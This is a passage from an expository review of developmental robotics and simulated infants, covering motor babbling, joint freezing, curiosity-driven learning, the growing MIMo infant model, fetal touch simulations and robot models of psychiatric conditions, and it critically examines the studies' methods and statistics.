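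Thelen and Smith, in *Dynamic Systems Theories*, conclude that development consists of many processes that constantly affect one another, over periods from milliseconds to years. They compare it to a mountain stream, where an eddy can last for days although the water contains no plan for it. If they are right, a description of the adult skill leaves out much of the explanation, because the skill depends on how the child acquired it.

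The theory is hard to test on infants because so much changes at once. An infant's body gets bigger, heavier and stronger. Its sight sharpens and its nerves carry signals faster. Its learning system also changes as the infant practises different things, finds different things rewarding and knows more. Thelen could add weight to an infant's leg, but could not let the legs grow for six months while the brain stayed the same. With an artificial body, researchers can change the body, the senses or the learning system and keep the other two the same, which is what Hoffmann and Pfeifer mean when they say that a robot's growth and development can be emulated.

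### Moving at random

A learner that knows nothing about its body can start by sending random motor commands and recording what it senses after each one, which researchers call motor babbling. Suppose a robot makes a thousand random arm movements and stores the joint angles and hand position each time. To reach a cup, it can find the stored hand position nearest to the cup and reuse the joint angles stored with it. More sophisticated programs fit a smooth function to the records so that they can also estimate positions the arm has never visited.

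A learner can also use babbling to find out which things in view belong to its own body. In *Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025), a simulated infant made random movements for 10,000 time steps. A program picked out blobs of colour in the images from the infant's eyes, tracked each blob from one image to the next, and compared its path with the readings from the joints. If the correlation was above 0.6, the program classed the blob as a hand and stored its colour and size, without anyone having to label hands in the images.

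A face is harder because its owner can't see it. Cynthia Breazeal's group had a robot babble with its face while a person imitated each expression. The robot sensed the positions of its own features, saw the person's, and learned to match the two. Afterwards it could imitate expressions that were new to it. As Smith and Breazeal point out, adults often imitate infants in this way. However, the robot's builders had already given it the ability to track facial features and a rough mapping between the regions of its face and a person's.

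Random movement soon becomes inadequate as the number of joints grows. A body with 46 degrees of freedom, each limited to three positions, has about nine billion trillion possible postures, and no infant tries more than a tiny fraction of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways a learner could narrow the search, either by using fewer joints or by choosing more carefully what to practise.

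### Freezing and freeing joints

The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein proposed that learners begin by making their bodies simpler. Veskos and Demiris describe three stages of this process in *Developmental acquisition of entrainment skills in robot swinging*. First the learner holds the outer joints stiff, or "freezes" them. After mastering the joints nearer the trunk, it frees the outer joints and learns to use them too. Finally, once it controls the whole body, it can use forces that arise from its own movement. Freezing can greatly reduce the number of possible postures. An arm with seven degrees of freedom and three positions for each has 2,187 postures, but only nine if the learner freezes all except two.

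In *Adaptivity through alternate freeing and freezing of degrees of freedom*, Lungarella and Berthouze (2002) tested the idea on a small humanoid robot that learned to swing. Earlier work had shown that starting with fewer joints made exploration more efficient, though it did not always lead to the best swinging. When they disturbed the robot as it swung, freeing the joints one after another was no longer enough, and the robot coped only if it alternately froze and freed them. They note that infants show a similar alternation partway through learning a skill. In a follow-up, *Motor skill acquisition under environmental perturbations*, Berthouze and Lungarella still count the earlier experiment as support for Bernstein's first stage.

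Veskos and Demiris also tried the swinging task and got the opposite result. Their robot hung from a bar, with motors moving its hips and knees, and a webcam measured how far it swung. With the hips alone it reached an amplitude of 163 units in the camera image, and with the knees alone only 61. When both moved from the start, it reached between 198 and 206. When the knees started moving later, it reached about 190 and took far longer to settle into a steady swing.

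The two results conflict less than they seem to. Veskos and Demiris's robot did not learn anything. It ran on a pair of oscillators, equations that generate a rhythm and synchronize with the swing, and the experimenters had chosen the settings. Freezing is supposed to make learning easier, so a robot with nothing to learn gets the delay without the benefit. Still, the experiment is a useful warning that a sequence seen in infants need not be good for every task.

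It isn't always clear that infants are freezing anything, either. Veskos and Demiris report that the most widely cited example of freezing was the disappearance of newborn stepping, which Thelen's experiments traced largely to heavy legs. Reaching may be a better example, since infants begin to use the arm's joints in order from the shoulder outwards. This order need not follow a built-in timetable. Stulp and Oudeyer (2017) argue in *Proximodistal Exploration in Motor Learning as an Emergent Property of Optimization* that it can emerge by itself when a learner tries to improve its movements. This may be because turning the shoulder moves the hand further than turning the wrist does. If a straight arm is 30 centimetres long, turning the shoulder by 10 degrees moves the fingertips about 5 centimetres, while turning the wrist by the same angle, with a 6-centimetre hand, moves them only about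 1 centimetre. A learner whose hand is still missing by a wide margin therefore gains most by adjusting the shoulder.

### Learning driven by curiosity

Freezing limits which joints a learner uses, but the learner still has to choose what to do with them. A program that predicts the results of its actions can use its prediction errors to make this choice. The simplest rule is to choose the action whose result it predicts worst. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, explain why this fails outside the laboratory. If a television in the room shows only "snow", practice never makes the next image predictable, so the robot will stare at it for hours.

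A better rule rewards a fall in the error, but this rule can also fail in front of the television. The robot predicts the snow badly with its eyes open and darkness perfectly with its eyes closed, so the error drops every time it closes its eyes. A robot that compares each moment with the one before will therefore keep opening and closing its eyes.

Oudeyer and Kaplan's solution was to compare errors only within the same kind of situation. Their program sorts its experiences into regions, each with its own predictor. At first there is a single region. When a region holds more than 50 experiences, the program splits it in two, placing the cut so that the results within each half are as alike as possible. It then calculates

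error = (predicted sensation − actual sensation)²

learning progress = average error some time ago − average recent error

with both averages taken from the same region. In the version that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe, each average typically covers about 25 errors, and the older one starts 15 errors further back. Some made-up figures show the effect:

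| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the snow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Keeping the eyes closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning the head towards a toy | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The robot usually chooses the action with the highest expected progress, but occasionally picks one at random. In this example, it practises turning its head. Once it can predict the results well, the error stops falling, so progress drops to zero and the robot switches to another activity. The rule quantifies psychologists' long-standing but vague suggestion that people prefer things that are neither too familiar nor too strange. Oudeyer cites more recent experiments that found this preference in infants.

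In the Playground experiment, the researchers put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot had three ready-made movements: turning its head (two settings), hitting with a leg (two settings), and crouching to bite (one setting). Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The program had no information about how the movements and sensors were connected. It would have learned little by acting at random, because most bites and hits would have missed.

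In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot went through a sequence of behaviors that nobody had programmed. It began by doing everything about equally often, then mostly looked around. Next it bit in all directions, then hit out in all directions, without aiming at either toy. It went back to looking, this time around one of the objects, and finally bit the toy that could be bitten and hit the one that could be hit.

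Each run on the physical robot took nearly a day, so to see how regular the pattern was, the researchers built a simulation from several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran the program in it 200 times. The complete sequence of looking, then unaimed biting and hitting, then aimed biting and hitting appeared in 34% of the simulated runs. The simulated robot reached a period of repeatedly biting the right toy in every run, and a period of repeatedly hitting the right one in 78% of runs.

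The activities tended to appear in order of how many settings they require, which makes the order of the stages less surprising. Looking takes two settings, aimed biting three and aimed hitting four. The engineers did not program this order, but they divided the robot's behaviour into looking, biting and hitting, and decided how many settings each would have. With different ready-made movements, the robot would probably have gone through different stages. Oudeyer would reply that infants' stages arise in much the same way, from the interaction of curiosity with a particular body and its surroundings. The simulated runs support part of this view, because some reversed the usual order even though the program was always the same. A child who develops in an unusual order therefore need not have anything wrong with them.

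### Learning by self-touch

Infants also explore their own bodies, touching their faces and heads first, then their trunks, and later their hips, legs and feet. When an infant touches its knee, it feels the contact on both the hand and the knee and senses the posture of its arm, which makes self-touch a good way to learn how the body is laid out.

Zarifis and colleagues gave their simulated infant, Baby Sophia, rewards for touching itself. Its skin had 17,175 touch sensors, far too many to learn from directly, so the program averaged them into 68 regions, 34 on each side of the body. The first touch ever on a region earned 5 points, and the first touch in a new practice session earned 1. Further touches in the same session earned

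0.5 × (2 ÷ (1 + e^(0.5 × (n − 10))) − 1)

where n is the number of times the infant has already touched that region. This starts at almost half a point, falls to zero at ten touches and then becomes a penalty, which pushes the infant to move on. There were also bonuses for a particular hand reaching a new region, for touching many different regions, and for using both hands about equally.

In the most successful of three training schedules, every session started from the same posture for the first 4 million time steps, and the starting posture varied for the next 4 million. The infant then touched 32 of 34 body parts, compared with 26 when the starting posture stayed the same for all 8 million steps and 24 when it varied throughout. All three versions had the same body, rewards and amount of practice, so the difference must come from the schedule or from chance. Chance can't be ruled out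 because the comparison doesn't show how much repeated runs of one schedule differ.

In a second task, the simulated infant had to watch its own hands, which real infants do most often in their third month. The researchers used a form of freezing, letting it move only one arm at a time before giving it both. It ended up keeping its left hand in view of both eyes at least 98% of the time and almost never looking at its right, although the reward was the same for either hand and seeing both together would have earned four times as much. Watching its left hand earned a steady reward, and its random variations in movement were too small to lead it to a better one.

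Zarifis and colleagues attribute both skills to curiosity alone. That gives curiosity too much credit, because the designers also set a goal by adding a bonus for using both hands equally. The Playground rule contains no such goals. Zarifis and colleagues also report that self-touch progressed much as it does in infants, but they don't give the order in which the simulated infant touched each body part. Real infants work from head to foot, so comparing the order would be easy and would be a much better test than counting the parts touched.

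### A body that ages from birth to two years

Baby Sophia's exploration changed with practice, but its body stayed the same, as it does in most artificial infants. The iCub always has the body of a child about four years old, and MIMo, the simulated infant that Baby Sophia is based on, originally had the body of an 18-month-old. *MIMo grows!* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version whose age researchers can set anywhere from birth to 24 months.

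MIMo's body consists of simple shapes such as spheres and capsules. To make it age, López and colleagues fitted a curve to measurements of real children for each body part, so that the limbs, trunk and head each grow at their own rate. They kept the density of each part constant, so its weight increases in proportion to its volume. The resulting height, weight and head size agree well with the World Health Organization's growth data.

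Strength was harder because few people have measured infants' muscle strength. The researchers assumed that the strength at a joint grows in proportion to the volume of the body part that moves it. They then laid MIMo on its back and ran the motors that lift the head and the leg at full power. Older bodies lifted both faster. Overall, MIMo managed these movements at a younger age than infants do, but the comparison isn't quite fair because infants have to learn to make them.

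The senses change too. Young infants see fine detail poorly, so the program blurs what MIMo sees. It treats each image as a sum of striped patterns, from broad stripes to fine ones, and multiplies the strength of each pattern by

1 − f ÷ a

Here f is the number of stripes per degree of vision, and a is the value of f for the finest pattern an infant of that age can see. If a is 4, a pattern with two stripes per degree keeps half its contrast, and patterns with four or more disappear. As MIMo's age increases, a increases too, and finer patterns become visible.

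Nerve signals also take time to travel, so the program can delay each sensation and command by a set number of 5-millisecond steps. López and colleagues trained MIMo to reach for a target with sensory delays of 0, 50 and 200 milliseconds. It learned in every case, but more slowly with longer delays, and at 200 milliseconds its hand wavered on the way to the target. The movements looked a little like ataxia, a loss of coordination seen in some neurological patients. People probably compensate for such delays by predicting the results of their movements, with the help of the cerebellum, and MIMo has no equivalent mechanism.

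MIMo lets researchers vary both the body and the senses. It has no hearing, sense of smell or caregiver yet. Its strength at each age is an educated guess, and that guess is important for the most informative experiment with MIMo so far.

### Learning to roll over

Most infants learn to roll over between two and seven months, when their bodies, brains and experience are all changing quickly. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, Philipp, López and Triesch (2026) tried to find out how much the body contributes. They gave the same learning program the same amount of practice in bodies aged 1, 3, 6 and 9 months. Each MIMo started on its back and had to get onto its front. It controlled 46 degrees of freedom and sensed the state of its joints and the position and motion of its head, but it could not see or feel touch.

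The program used reinforcement learning, which means that it tried out movements, received a numerical reward after each step and adjusted itself to earn more. To calculate the reward, the researchers measured which way the chest and pelvis were facing. Their average, ρ, is −1 when MIMo lies flat on its back and 1 when it lies flat on its front. The reward for each step of a hundredth of a second was

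500, if ρ has reached 0.95

100 × (ρ after the step − ρ before it) − 0.02 × (sum of the squared motor commands), otherwise

MIMo receives the 500 points for completing a roll. This reward alone would be nearly useless, because a beginner waving its limbs about might never roll over and so never receive it. The second line therefore rewards each bit of turning. MIMo cannot gain points by rocking back and forth, because it loses the same points when it turns back. The last term penalizes effort. Because it squares the commands, one joint working at full power is penalized as much as four working at half power.

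Practice lasted a million steps, or just under three hours of simulated time. Chance plays a large part in this kind of learning, so the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, producing 18 models each for ages 1, 3 and 6 months, and 36 for 9 months. They tested each model 40 times and counted it as successful if it rolled over at least 30 times.

More models succeeded in older bodies, and they rolled faster. The program and the amount of practice were the same at every age, so brain and experience could not explain this. Older bodies are bigger and stronger, so to separate the effects of size and strength, the researchers tested the trained models in mixed bodies, such as one with the size of a nine-month-old and the strength of a three-month-old. Few models succeeded at any size with the strength of a one-month-old, and size made little difference once the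 body had the strength of a six- or nine-month-old. Philipp and colleagues conclude that muscle growth does more than body growth to allow rolling to emerge.

This agrees with Thelen's finding that strength can decide whether a movement appears. A little extra weight stopped babies from stepping, probably because they were already close to the limit of their strength. A MIMo with six-month strength apparently had some to spare, so changing its size hardly affected its rolling.

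The models, however, learned in ordinary bodies and used mixed ones only during the tests. So the tests show that a model needs strength to carry out a roll, but not that a small, strong infant would learn to roll as easily as a large one. To find that out, the researchers would have to train new models in the mixed bodies from the start. The ages also depend on the rule that strength follows volume. If real infants gain strength faster or more slowly than that, the conclusion that strength matters could still hold, but the age at which MIMo is strong enough would change.

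### Does MIMo roll like an infant?

Some infants roll over by keeping an arm and a leg still and swinging the other two across, while others move all four limbs. Philipp and colleagues sorted MIMo's rolls into the categories that psychologists use for infants, according to which limbs stayed still and which moved before, with or after the trunk. They compared the six-month models with infants of 5 to 7 months, and the nine-month models with infants of 8 to 10 months.

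The researchers measured the match with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each pattern occurs in two groups. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the groups have no pattern in common. Every comparison between MIMo and infants gave a value below 0.3, which the researchers describe as a strong similarity.

A small calculation suggests more caution. Suppose there were only two patterns, and infants used the first in 80% of their rolls and the second in 20%, while MIMo did the reverse. Mixing the two groups gives 50% of each pattern, and the divergence is the average of how far each group departs from that mixture:

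0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.28

The two groups would have opposite preferences and still score below 0.3. The real comparisons involve six patterns, and some values may be much lower than this limit, but a score below it rules out less than it appears to.

The variety of MIMo's rolls is more impressive than the score, because the program was given no data from infants and no extra reward for rolling in different ways. Differences between models account for only part of the variety. More than four-fifths of the models used two or more patterns, apparently depending on how their limbs lay at the start. This suggests that infants, too, may roll in various ways because different starting postures call for different movements, and not because their control is still poor. Unlike infants, each model always rolled to the same side, which the researchers attribute to the learning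 method.

MIMo also rolled much faster than infants do. A six-month MIMo typically got from its back to its side in about half a second, roughly six times faster than an infant. To sort its rolls, the researchers had to adjust the psychologists' criteria, shortening the time window from 250 to 83 milliseconds and tripling the speed below which a limb counted as still. They suggest that MIMo may have rolled faster because it lacks many of an infant's physical limitations and its nerve signals arrived without delay. Slow movements may help infants stay in control when their signals arrive late. The second version of MIMo can simulate such delays, so the delay explanation is easy to test.

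The reward is a deeper problem. The researchers gave MIMo a single goal and a score, updated a hundred times a second, indicating whether it was getting closer. An infant has no such score, and may roll over for the first time while trying to see or reach something. The reward may also help explain why some of the one-month models learned to roll, which real one-month-olds don't do. Philipp and colleagues plan to add a reward for curiosity, and they ask readers to treat the present results as qualitative.

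They also plan to let MIMo grow while it learns, which may be the most important change. In this experiment, the nine-month MIMo began its three hours of practice with a nine-month-old's strength and no experience, whereas a real infant of that age has spent months kicking, reaching and lifting its head. The experiment therefore shows what different bodies allow a beginner to do, but it doesn't test Thelen and Smith's claim that earlier experience shapes later learning. Researchers could test that claim by comparing a MIMo that practises continuously from one month to nine with one that starts at nine months and gets the same total amount of practice. The growing MIMo might do better because of habits it learned while it was weak, or worse because it had to unlearn them.

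## Which experiments are possible on an artificial infant but not on a real one?

Human fetuses start to move at about eight weeks, and later in pregnancy their limbs often touch the wall of the uterus, the umbilical cord and their own bodies. *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* argues that a fetus learns about its body from the consequences of these movements. Ultrasound scans can show how often a fetus touches its face, but to find out whether it would do so as often with less sensitive hands, someone would have to rearrange the touch receptors in its skin.

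*Embodied Brain Model for Understanding Functional Neural Development of Fetuses and Infants* (2020) gives technical and ethical reasons why such causal claims are hard to test on human fetuses. Premature birth comes closest to an experiment, since it takes a fetus out of the uterus weeks early. But it also changes how the infant breathes and feeds, and often brings illness and medical treatment, so any later difference has several possible causes. Philipp and colleagues also gave one learning program bodies of four different ages, which no one could do with a child.

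### How far the kittens go

Researchers can do more with animals than with infants. The kittens that rode in Held and Hein's trolley did not learn to guide their paws by sight, but they might have been frightened or inactive. In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested this by having each kitten walk with one eye open and ride with the other open. The kittens later avoided an apparent drop when they used the eye that had been open while they walked, but not when they used the other. General fear can't explain that, because it would have affected their behavior with both eyes.

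Attention was harder to rule out. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues had kittens that rode instead of walking watch toy cars race around a track. These kittens learned to avoid the drop, so the original riders may have failed because they paid too little attention to their surroundings. An experimenter can't hold a kitten's level of attention constant or send it another kitten's motor commands.

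In *The Contribution of Active Body Movement to Visual Development in Evolutionary Robots*, Suzuki, Floreano and Di Paolo ran a robot version of the experiment in a physics simulation. Their wheeled robot had a movable camera that gave it a coarse image of 25 grey patches. The image fed five intermediate units, which helped control the wheels and the camera. An evolutionary algorithm set the connections from these units to the motors, favouring robots that drove straight ahead without hitting walls. The connections from the image to the units started out random in every robot and changed as it moved, through a learning rule that tuned the units to the main patterns in what the robot saw.

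The researchers let these visual connections develop in the best robots for two minutes of simulated time. Active robots drove themselves. Passive robots could still move their cameras, but the researchers overrode their wheel commands and made them spin on the spot or drive in small circles. The researchers then froze the connections and let every robot drive freely. In ten tests per condition, the active robots drove significantly better than the passive ones.

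Next they switched off three of the five intermediate units in the passive robots, and the robots drove better. Those units had apparently become sensitive to features of the image that interfered with steering. Doing the same to a kitten would be very difficult, because a researcher would first have to find the cells responsible.

However, the experiment is less like the original than it looks, because a robot spinning on the spot sees different things from one driving across a room, whereas the two kittens had nearly the same view. Suzuki and colleagues accept that they have shown only that movement affects what a robot sees and therefore what it learns. They did not show the stronger claim that a learner also has to register its own movement, even if the images are identical.

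A simulator could test this claim by copying the active robot's images exactly to a passive one, but with this network the result is known in advance. The learning rule uses only the images and the activity they cause in the five units, so two robots with the same images and the same starting connections would finish with identical connections, whichever one was driving. Suzuki and colleagues propose adding sensors for body movement, such as gyroscopes. These could affect how the visual connections develop only if the learning rule also used their signals.

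### A fetus with a different skin

Yasuo Kuniyoshi's group at the University of Tokyo has simulated human fetuses in software since 2006. *Developmental simulation of a musculoskeletal and nervous system*, a project page from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), describes the first bodies as spheres and cylinders with 198 muscles. The group later added a more realistic skin with over 1,500 touch points, which researchers can redistribute.

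These fetuses move using oscillators rather than random commands. Each muscle has its own oscillator, which generates a rhythm and responds to that muscle's length and tension. The oscillators are not directly connected, but they interact because when one muscle pulls on the body, it stretches others. Kuniyoshi (2019), in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour*, describes a 12-legged robot that works on a similar principle. It began to walk within seconds. When it hit a wall, its legs lost their rhythm, settled into a new one about two and a half seconds later and carried it in another direction, all without learning or reward.

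In *A Developmental Nervous System Model for Fetal Reflexive Behaviors*, Mori and Kuniyoshi (2010) used a simulated fetus to test their hypothesis that two behaviors of real fetuses develop through touch: moving one arm or leg by itself and touching the face with the hands. They connected every touch sensor to the circuits of every muscle, and a connection became stronger whenever its sensor and muscle were active together. One version of the fetus had sensors distributed as in human skin, densely on the face, hands and feet and sparsely elsewhere, while the other had them spread evenly over the body.

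When an arm moves through fluid, the fluid presses on the hand. A human-like hand has many sensors that detect this pressure, so their connections to the arm's muscles strengthen quickly, and the next touch makes those muscles contract harder. The limbs then move more jerkily, which makes the hand more likely to touch the face. When it does, the dense sensors in the hand and face respond together, which strengthens the connections to the muscles that produced the contact.

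According to Kuniyoshi, jerky movements and face-touching both increased significantly more with the human-like skin. The jerky movements came first, as they do in real fetuses, and this order held when the researchers varied the strength of the connections from touch to muscle over a threefold range. The order is the more persuasive finding because nobody programmed it. But Kuniyoshi's explanation depends partly on posture, since a fetus's arms rest with the hands near the face. The experiment changed the skin but not the posture, so it can't show how much each contributes. The researchers could test this by keeping the human-like skin and changing the arms' resting position.

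### Inside and outside the uterus

Touch may also help to organise the brain. In adults, a strip of the cortex receives signals from the skin and muscles, with separate areas for the leg, trunk, arm and head. In 2012, Nakashima, Yamada and Kuniyoshi examined whether being in the uterus helps such a map to form (*Uterine environment guides organization of somatosensory area*). They simulated a 30-week, 1.2-kilogram fetus for 500 seconds in a uterus and 500 seconds outside one. In the uterus, its skin felt the fluid, the uterine wall and contact between its own body parts. Outside, it felt only the ground and contact between its own body parts.

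The researchers then gave the touch signals from the left side of the body to a statistical method that produces a map of 600 elements. Each element's activity is a weighted sum of the signals:

activity = w₁ × signal 1 + w₂ × signal 2 + …

The method searches for weights that keep each element inactive most of the time but occasionally very active, and it gives neighbouring elements similar weights. Nakashima and colleagues assigned an element to a body part if more than half of its strongest inputs came from that part. They could not assign 22% of the elements in the map from outside the uterus, compared with 11% in the map from inside.

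With the uterus, the share of elements that Nakashima and colleagues could assign to a body part rose from 78% to 89%, or from 468 elements to 534, an increase of 14%. The number they could not assign halved. They conclude that the uterus doubled the number of localised body representations, which these figures don't support. They also found that neighbouring elements belonged to the same body part more often in the uterus map. They don't report how many times they ran each simulation, so a second run might have given a noticeably different gap.

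### From fluid to body map

Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues made the same comparison with a far more detailed model in *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus* (2016). The model has the body of a fetus at 32 weeks, with 36 degrees of freedom, 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors, and a cortex with 2.6 million neurons and 5.3 billion connections. The neurons communicate by spikes, brief pulses like those of real nerve cells. In one condition the fetus floated in a uterus, and in the other it lay on a flat, rigid bed. Only the environment differed, while the body, nervous system, learning rule and learning time were the same.

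The cortex learned by a rule based on the timing of spikes. The connection from neuron A to neuron B gets stronger if a spike from A arrives shortly before B fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly after. The researchers made the weakening 20% larger than the strengthening, so a connection between neurons that fire at unrelated times gradually fades. A connection survives if one neuron regularly helps to set off the other, and that depends on which sensations tend to occur together.

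The environment determines that. When an arm moves through amniotic fluid, the fluid presses on the whole arm at once, so touch sensors all along it respond together. In air they feel almost nothing until the arm hits something. A hard bed also links parts of the body that would otherwise move independently. If the fetus pushes down with a leg, for instance, the force on its back changes too. Yamada and colleagues measured these effects by correlating the sensors' signals in pairs:

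| Signal | Pairs within one body part | Pairs in different body parts |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Much more correlated in the uterus | Slightly more correlated in the uterus |
| Proprioception | No significant difference | Less correlated in the uterus |

The researchers froze the connections after 1,000 seconds of learning, then stimulated the head, arm, trunk and leg. For each part, the cortex that had learned in the uterus had more regions that responded to that part alone. The fluid and the uterine wall thus seem to produce a clearer body map by making touch signals from the same part rise and fall together.

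The result for proprioception depends on keeping signals from different body parts separate. Yamada and colleagues recorded the proprioceptive signals from a whole-body movement and played them into the cortex, first all at once and then one body part at a time. Regions that responded to the whole movement but not to any single part made up 21.1% of the responding regions after learning in the uterus and 32.0% after learning on the bed.

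In a last step that is impossible with a child, the researchers put both cortices into identical newborn bodies, laid them on a bed and moved the right arm in view of the eyes. The cortex that had learned in the uterus had more regions that responded only when sight and bodily sensation arrived together. This supports the idea that newborns can connect the sight of their hand with the feel of it partly because of what they learned before birth.

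However, the researchers built part of the body map into the simulated cortex. They sorted the touch and proprioceptive signals by body part and sent each group to its own area, in the order found in real brains. Learning affected how selectively the regions responded and how far activity spread. Nakashima and colleagues' simpler model had no such layout built in, so it is better evidence that a map can emerge from touch alone.

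The learning had no effect on behaviour either. Park, Mori and colleagues (2017), in *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics*, point out that the cortex in this model does not influence the body's movements. Kuniyoshi defends this by arguing that the nerve fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord are still immature at that age. That is reasonable for a fetus, but the model therefore can't show whether a clearer body map would help the fetus move.

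### How many fetuses?

Yamada and colleagues ran only five simulations in each condition, yet they report P values below 10⁻²⁴ for the differences in correlation. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the environment made no difference. The test they used for these differences ranks all the measurements from both groups. With five runs per group, the ranks can be divided between the groups in 252 ways, so even if every uterus run ranked above every bed run, P could not fall below 2 ÷ 252, or about 0.008.

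The sample size in each test must therefore be larger than the number of runs. For the correlations, the samples seem to be pairs of sensors. The cortex received 912 touch signals, which form about 415,000 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because all the signals come from the same moving body. For the comparison of 21.1% with 32.0% (P = 0.031), the samples seem to be small patches of cortex, which also influence one another. Yamada and colleagues say that the five runs gave consistent results. Reporting the two percentages for each run would have been more informative than any of the P values.

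Five runs, even if consistent, all simulate the same quarter of an hour in the same fetus, with the same skeleton, muscles and pattern of long-range connections. More runs would make the estimate more precise, and with enough of them almost any difference would become statistically significant. But they would not show whether the result depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the stiffness of the uterine wall or the exact balance between strengthening and weakening. Testing that would require changing those settings and repeating the comparison.

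The two environments also differed in several ways at once. The bed had a hard surface and no fluid, buoyancy or surrounding wall. Because the fetus's movements depend on what its muscles sense, it probably moved differently there too. Taking the motor commands produced in the uterus and replaying them in the fetus on the bed would separate the effect of the surroundings from the effect of the movements. Testing a fetus in fluid but without a wall would help show which part of the uterus matters.

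Researchers could check some of this with later models. Kim, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi replaced the earlier spherical membrane with a soft uterus in *Simulating a Human Fetus in Soft Uterus* (2022). If the clearer body map depends on how pressure spreads over the skin, researchers ought to test it in the soft uterus too. EMFANT, one of the bodies on which López and colleagues replayed a real infant's movements, has a skin and skeleton taken from medical scans. It also has 5,000 touch sensors with adjustable properties, so researchers could use it to repeat Mori and Kuniyoshi's experiment on a more realistic body.

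### Does the prediction fit premature infants?

Yamada and colleagues showed that if fetuses learn as the model does, leaving the uterus early should blur their body maps and make it harder for them to combine the senses. Their work doesn't establish that real fetuses learn this way, but they cite supporting clinical studies, which found that premature infants are at high risk of problems with bodily sensation and with combining information from different senses.

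Those findings are consistent with the experiment, but they fit many other explanations equally well. Lack of oxygen, poor nutrition or painful treatment could also disturb the development of touch. The bed condition also differs from real premature birth, because hospitals don't leave premature infants on bare, rigid surfaces. Kuniyoshi calls the condition an extreme version of premature birth.

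The premature infants whose brain scans were used to build the model developed better than the simulation might lead one to fear. Yamada and colleagues took the pattern of long-range connections in the cortex from scans of 15 infants, who were born at about 29 weeks on average and scanned at about 39, after nearly ten weeks outside the uterus. All of them showed normal cognitive and motor development at about 18 months. However, the researchers had chosen infants without brain lesions, and general developmental tests might miss a slightly blurred body map.

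Brain imaging gives a more direct comparison. Dall'Orso and colleagues, in *Somatotopic Mapping of the Developing Sensorimotor Cortex in the Preterm Human Brain* (2018), stimulated the wrists, ankles and mouths of 35 premature infants before they reached full term. The responses in the cortex already had a distinct layout resembling the adult map. This rules out the crude prediction that a body map can't form outside the uterus. But the cortex of the simulated infant on the bed also had regions for single body parts, though fewer, so the finding doesn't contradict the model. A real test would compare premature infants with term-born infants of the same age since conception, and measure how much their responses to different body parts overlap.

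The model could also be tested in hospitals, where nurses often swaddle premature infants or position them so that they feel enclosed, somewhat as they would in the uterus. If the model is right, the enclosure should make touch signals within each body part more correlated, and infants who receive this care should develop clearer body maps than those who don't. Yamada and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the effect of this care on neural development was unexplored and that its developmental benefits were still controversial. Researchers could first simulate a fetus in a soft nest to find out how large a difference the model predicts, then look for that difference in infants.

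### The same embrace in two bodies

After birth, much of what an infant feels comes from being held. A simulated caregiver can hold a newborn and a two-month-old with exactly the same movements, which a real caregiver can't do. In *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) gave MIMo, the simulated infant from the rolling experiments, a simulated adult woman as a caregiver. They recorded an actor holding and stroking a newborn-sized doll in eight short scenes, then replayed the actor's movements on the simulated caregiver with MIMo in the doll's place. The program labels every touch on MIMo's skin as coming from the caregiver, MIMo's own body or something else.

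They replayed each scene with a newborn's body and a two-month-old's. The older body received a larger share of the caregiver's touch on its torso and, in several holds, a smaller share on its legs. They attribute this to size, because a larger body doesn't nestle in the arms as a newborn's does. Since the caregiver's movements and starting conditions were the same, the difference must come from the infant's body.

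A real caregiver, however, would adjust to a larger baby by moving their arms further apart or supporting the legs differently, which could cancel some of the difference. MIMo was also limp throughout, whereas real babies squirm, stiffen and grasp. Most of its self-touch happened because the caregiver pressed its limbs against its body, so the simulation is weak evidence about how infants explore themselves while someone holds them.

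Vaculinova and Hoffmann checked the touch data by covering the actor's upper body in skin-safe paint, having the actor hold the doll in three poses and photographing where the paint came off. The simulation detected most of the painted areas, though sometimes slightly out of place, and it largely missed contact with the head. MIMo's head is a sphere, and the markers on the doll's head kept it from settling into the actor's arms. For now, this makes the simulator a poor tool for studying how a baby's head rests on a shoulder.

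### Robots with altered controllers

Researchers can also alter the controller while keeping the body and surroundings the same. Some have done this to model psychiatric and developmental conditions. Their robots usually run on networks that predict what the robot will sense next. The network can reduce its prediction errors by adjusting the state of a set of slowly changing units. This state represents what the robot is trying to do, and researchers call it the robot's intention.

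In one theory of schizophrenia, communication between higher and lower levels of the brain is disrupted. Yamashita and Tani, in *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia* (2012), tested the effect of such a disruption on a humanoid robot that had learned to handle objects. When they slightly disturbed the connections in the robot's neural network, it behaved normally, but prediction errors arose inside the network without any unexpected event outside. When the disturbance was severe, the robot's behaviour also became disorganised.

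Yamashita and Tani compare the first result to the experience of some patients, who feel that something other than themselves is controlling their movements. Similarly, the network keeps correcting its intention in response to errors that its own faulty connections produced. This clearly explains how a small fault could cause a strange experience without visibly changing behaviour. But the robot isn't known to experience anything. The researchers measured a number in its network and proposed that it would correspond to a feeling in a person.

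Idei and colleagues, in *A Neurorobotics Simulation of Autistic Behavior Induced by Unusual Sensory Precision* (2018), altered how seriously a robot takes its errors. Their network estimates how much each sensation normally varies, and weights the error accordingly:

weighted error = (predicted sensation − actual sensation)² ÷ expected variance

Suppose the squared difference is 0.04. If the network predicts a variance of 0.04, the weighted error is 1. If it predicts ten times that variance, the weighted error falls to 0.1, and the network treats the difference as noise. If it predicts a tenth of that variance, the weighted error rises to 10, and the network reacts strongly to a difference it should mostly ignore.

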